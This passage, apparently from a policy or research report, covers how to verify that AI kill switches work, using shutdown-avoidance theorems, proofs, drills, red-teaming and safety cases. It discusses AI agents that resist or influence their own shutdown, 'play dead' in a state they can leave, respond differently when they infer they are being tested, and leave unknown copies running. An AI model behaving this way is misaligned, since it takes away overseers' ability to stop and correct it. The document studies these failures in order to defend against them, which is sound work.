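2. Swap the value of being shut down with the value of another state that the agent can reach and keep returning to.
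3. The altered goal still fits the training, because the agent never encountered either state there.
4. Under the altered goal the agent carries on, because it can collect the higher value repeatedly, whereas it can shut down only once.

Suppose shutting down is worth 20, the other state is worth 1 each time the agent visits it, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Staying in the other state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent shuts down. If the values of the two states are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and staying is worth 20 × 10 = 200, so the agent doesn't shut down.

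If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half if n is 1 and 99 per cent if n is 99.

This is a proportion of goals. To turn it into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient, that no reward is negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the new situation never leads back to one the agent saw in training. They call these assumptions simplifications and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

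Thorstad finds Krakovna and Kramar's equal-likelihood assumption implausible. He imagines somebody who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time and walks away because they know that stealing is wrong. Under the assumption, an artificial agent would have at most an even chance of walking away, and every further option, such as using the snake to scare children, would reduce that chance. Thorstad argues that trained models learn general concepts such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It may likewise have learned to honour shutdown requests in general.

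This is a convincing objection to using n/(n + 1) as a forecast. *The Veto Variable* also leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It notes that Alexander Turner, whose earlier theorems Krakovna and Kramar build on, has argued that trained systems don't necessarily optimise their reward.

But Thorstad doesn't show that a model's willingness to stop carries over to unfamiliar situations. He accepts that models perform imperfectly in such situations, and that it would be reasonable to worry that training includes too few shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, Qwen's non-compliance rate was 13 times as high on one set of programming tasks as on another, and a real emergency could differ from both sets much more than they differ from each other.

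Smaller changes are easier to analyse. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, consider agents that come close to maximising a known reward. They prove that if all such agents would shut down within N steps on average in one environment, agents at least twice as close to the maximum would do so within N + 1 steps in a sufficiently similar one.

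An agent might "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can make such a state available. A tester therefore has to check both that the agent appears to have stopped and that it stays off.

For language models, Gunter and colleagues give an upper limit on how quickly the chance that a model fails to shut down can grow as its inputs move away from those in the tests. This limit would be most useful to an operator who can keep everyday use close to the test conditions, and least useful in an unforeseen emergency.

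### What a mathematical proof leaves to check

A proof about an idealised agent covers every situation in its mathematical model, which no set of tests can do. But it applies to a trained model only if that model meets the proof's conditions. The main shutdown proofs leave different things to check:

| Proved result | A condition that somebody would have to check |
|---|---|
| Thornley: a neutral agent never pays to change its chance of shutdown | The model has no preference between shorter and longer runs, even in situations unlike its training |
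| Carey and Everitt: a shutdown-instructable agent is beneficial on average | The person always asks for a shutdown when she should |
| Nayebi: an agent with ranked scores waits for approval | The scores it has learned are accurate enough in every situation |
| Orseau and Armstrong: Q-learning isn't biased by interruptions | The agent keeps trying every action in every situation |

It can be easier to test a condition that would lead a model to stop in a catastrophe than to test whether it stops. Testers can offer the model harmless choices between shorter and longer runs, but they can't stage a catastrophe.

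A model that nearly meets a condition of Thornley's proof may still try to influence its shutdown. The Qwen3-8B model that Cullen and colleagues trained chose almost evenly between run lengths, but still gave a probability of nearly 30 per cent to paying to influence its shutdown. The proof has other conditions besides a lack of preference between run lengths, and it doesn't establish how quickly the guarantee weakens when a model only roughly meets them.

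The model's surroundings also have to match the proof's assumptions. A theorem about an agent with one shutdown button doesn't cover passwords the agent has acquired or copies of it on other servers. Carey's proposal for a small shutdown module avoids part of this difficulty, because engineers could prove properties of the code that runs. They would still have to test the hardware and network the module depends on, and the people who operate it.

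### Live drills

In *ShutdownMod*, a model that chooses to terminate may not have ended any running process. A live drill can check whether processes actually end. Operators order a working system to stop, then confirm that all of it has stopped.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, suggests turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and penalizing companies that don't comply. ControlAI compares this to the hourly test messages on the hotline between Moscow and Washington.

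The proof-test formula gives a rough estimate of how often drills would be needed. Suppose a software change breaks the kill switch once every five years on average, and a drill finds every such fault. Drills every six months would give an average probability of failure of 0.2 × 0.5 / 2 = 5 per cent, which is only level 1. Monthly drills would reduce this to 0.8 per cent (level 2), and daily drills to 0.03 per cent (level 3). Users would be unlikely to accept a daily shutdown of every service, but operators could stop one agent or a few servers each day and hold full drills less often.

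Green and Bell's advice on proof tests applies to these drills too. They recommend specifying how quickly the system should respond, recording the condition in which testers found and left it, and noting whether it would have worked in a real emergency. Drills should be unannounced, because staff who know the date may fix faults beforehand, and the result would then overstate how reliable the switch usually is. They should also take place under normal conditions, because a shutdown at a quiet hour with every engineer present could miss important problems.

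Drills are good at finding practical faults, such as expired passwords, unreachable staff and programs that restart automatically. Two events in 2026 served as accidental drills. In June, Anthropic successfully withdrew two models. In July, the Virginia data centres switched to backup power, which showed that cutting them off from the grid would not necessarily stop them. The crisis exercises that RAND described in 2025 instead covered the decisions people would have to make.

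A drill that only pauses an agent may reveal little about whether it would resist a real shutdown, because the agent loses so little work. If an agent produces 10 units of work in a week, a five-minute pause loses about 0.005 units, whereas ending its task permanently halfway through the week loses 5, about a thousand times as much. Some drills should therefore end the task permanently, and the agent should have no way to tell these drills from temporary ones. Operators also can't use a drill to confirm that a copy they don't know about has shut down.

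Drills should include forged shutdown orders as well, because a needless shutdown isn't safe if a hospital depends on the AI service, even though HSE's guidance classes a fault that causes one as a safe failure. Operators would also learn what a model does after a signature check fails, which *ShutdownMod* didn't test.

### Independent red-teaming

A red team looks for conditions in which a system fails, so it can find rare combinations of circumstances that tests on a random sample of ordinary requests would probably miss. Biyani and colleagues suggest using other AI models to search automatically for forged shutdown requests that agents accept.

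If a red team finds a failure that others can reproduce, it has proved that the switch can fail. A report of no failures is harder to interpret. Kaur shows that its value depends on how much more often the team would report a fault in an unreliable system than in a reliable one:

| Chance of reporting a fault in an unreliable system | Chance of reporting a fault in a reliable system | How much a clean report cuts the odds of unreliability |
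|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 90% | Not at all |

These percentages are illustrative. Developers could measure them for a real red team by giving it some systems with known faults, such as models deliberately trained to misbehave, which Biyani and colleagues recommend using in shutdown tests. If a red team found only half of the faulty models and wrongly reported a fault in 10 per cent of sound ones, a clean report would cut the odds of unreliability by a factor of just 1.8. The true reduction might be even smaller, because deliberate faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

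Red teams can also miss a fault because nobody thinks to test the conditions that would expose it. Kaur adds that a model might use the same strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. Varied attacks would then all get the same response, so further attempts would add little evidence.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Kaur describes its purpose as deciding whether several kinds of evidence together justify deployment. For a kill switch, the overall claim might be that authorised people can stop every copy of a system within an hour and keep it stopped. That would need at least four supporting claims:

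| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators know where every copy is running | Server records and security checks on the weights | Someone has stolen a copy |
| Genuine orders get through and forged ones don't | Drills with both kinds of order | Someone has stolen the signing key |
| The model stops, or software stops it anyway | Clean tests, red-teaming and proofs about the software | The model recognises tests, and the software has an untested fault |
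| A fallback works if the main switch fails | Drills that cut off the network and all sources of power | The same problem disables both |

Setting out the argument like this shows where evidence is missing. A developer might have thousands of successful shutdown tests but no reliable record of where its model is running, and a high test score would hide that gap.

A safety case must also justify how it combines probabilities. Suppose the main switch fails 1 per cent of the time and the fallback fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half the main switch's failures happen because nobody can reach the data centre's operator, who is also needed for the fallback, both fail at least 0.5 per cent of the time, which is at least five times as often. Colgan and colleagues gave a similar warning about multiplying the probabilities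 in their ladder of responses.

The developer is likely to write the safety case because it usually has the most information, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable conclusion. An independent reviewer could try to refute each claim, though it would miss any false assumption it shared with the developer.

The system cards developers published in 2026 contain some of the evidence a safety case would need. A clean record in some settings doesn't establish reliability in others, as OpenAI cautioned about GPT-6 Astra. A safety case would therefore have to name the settings it covers, and the operator would have to keep the system within them.

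A kill switch's approval would also need to state what would make it invalid, such as a new version of the model, a failed drill or the discovery of an unknown copy. An approval that lapsed automatically after such events would not be the permanent certificate that Singh's attacker depends on. Anthropic has already revised one judgement of this kind, its rating of the risk from misalignment.
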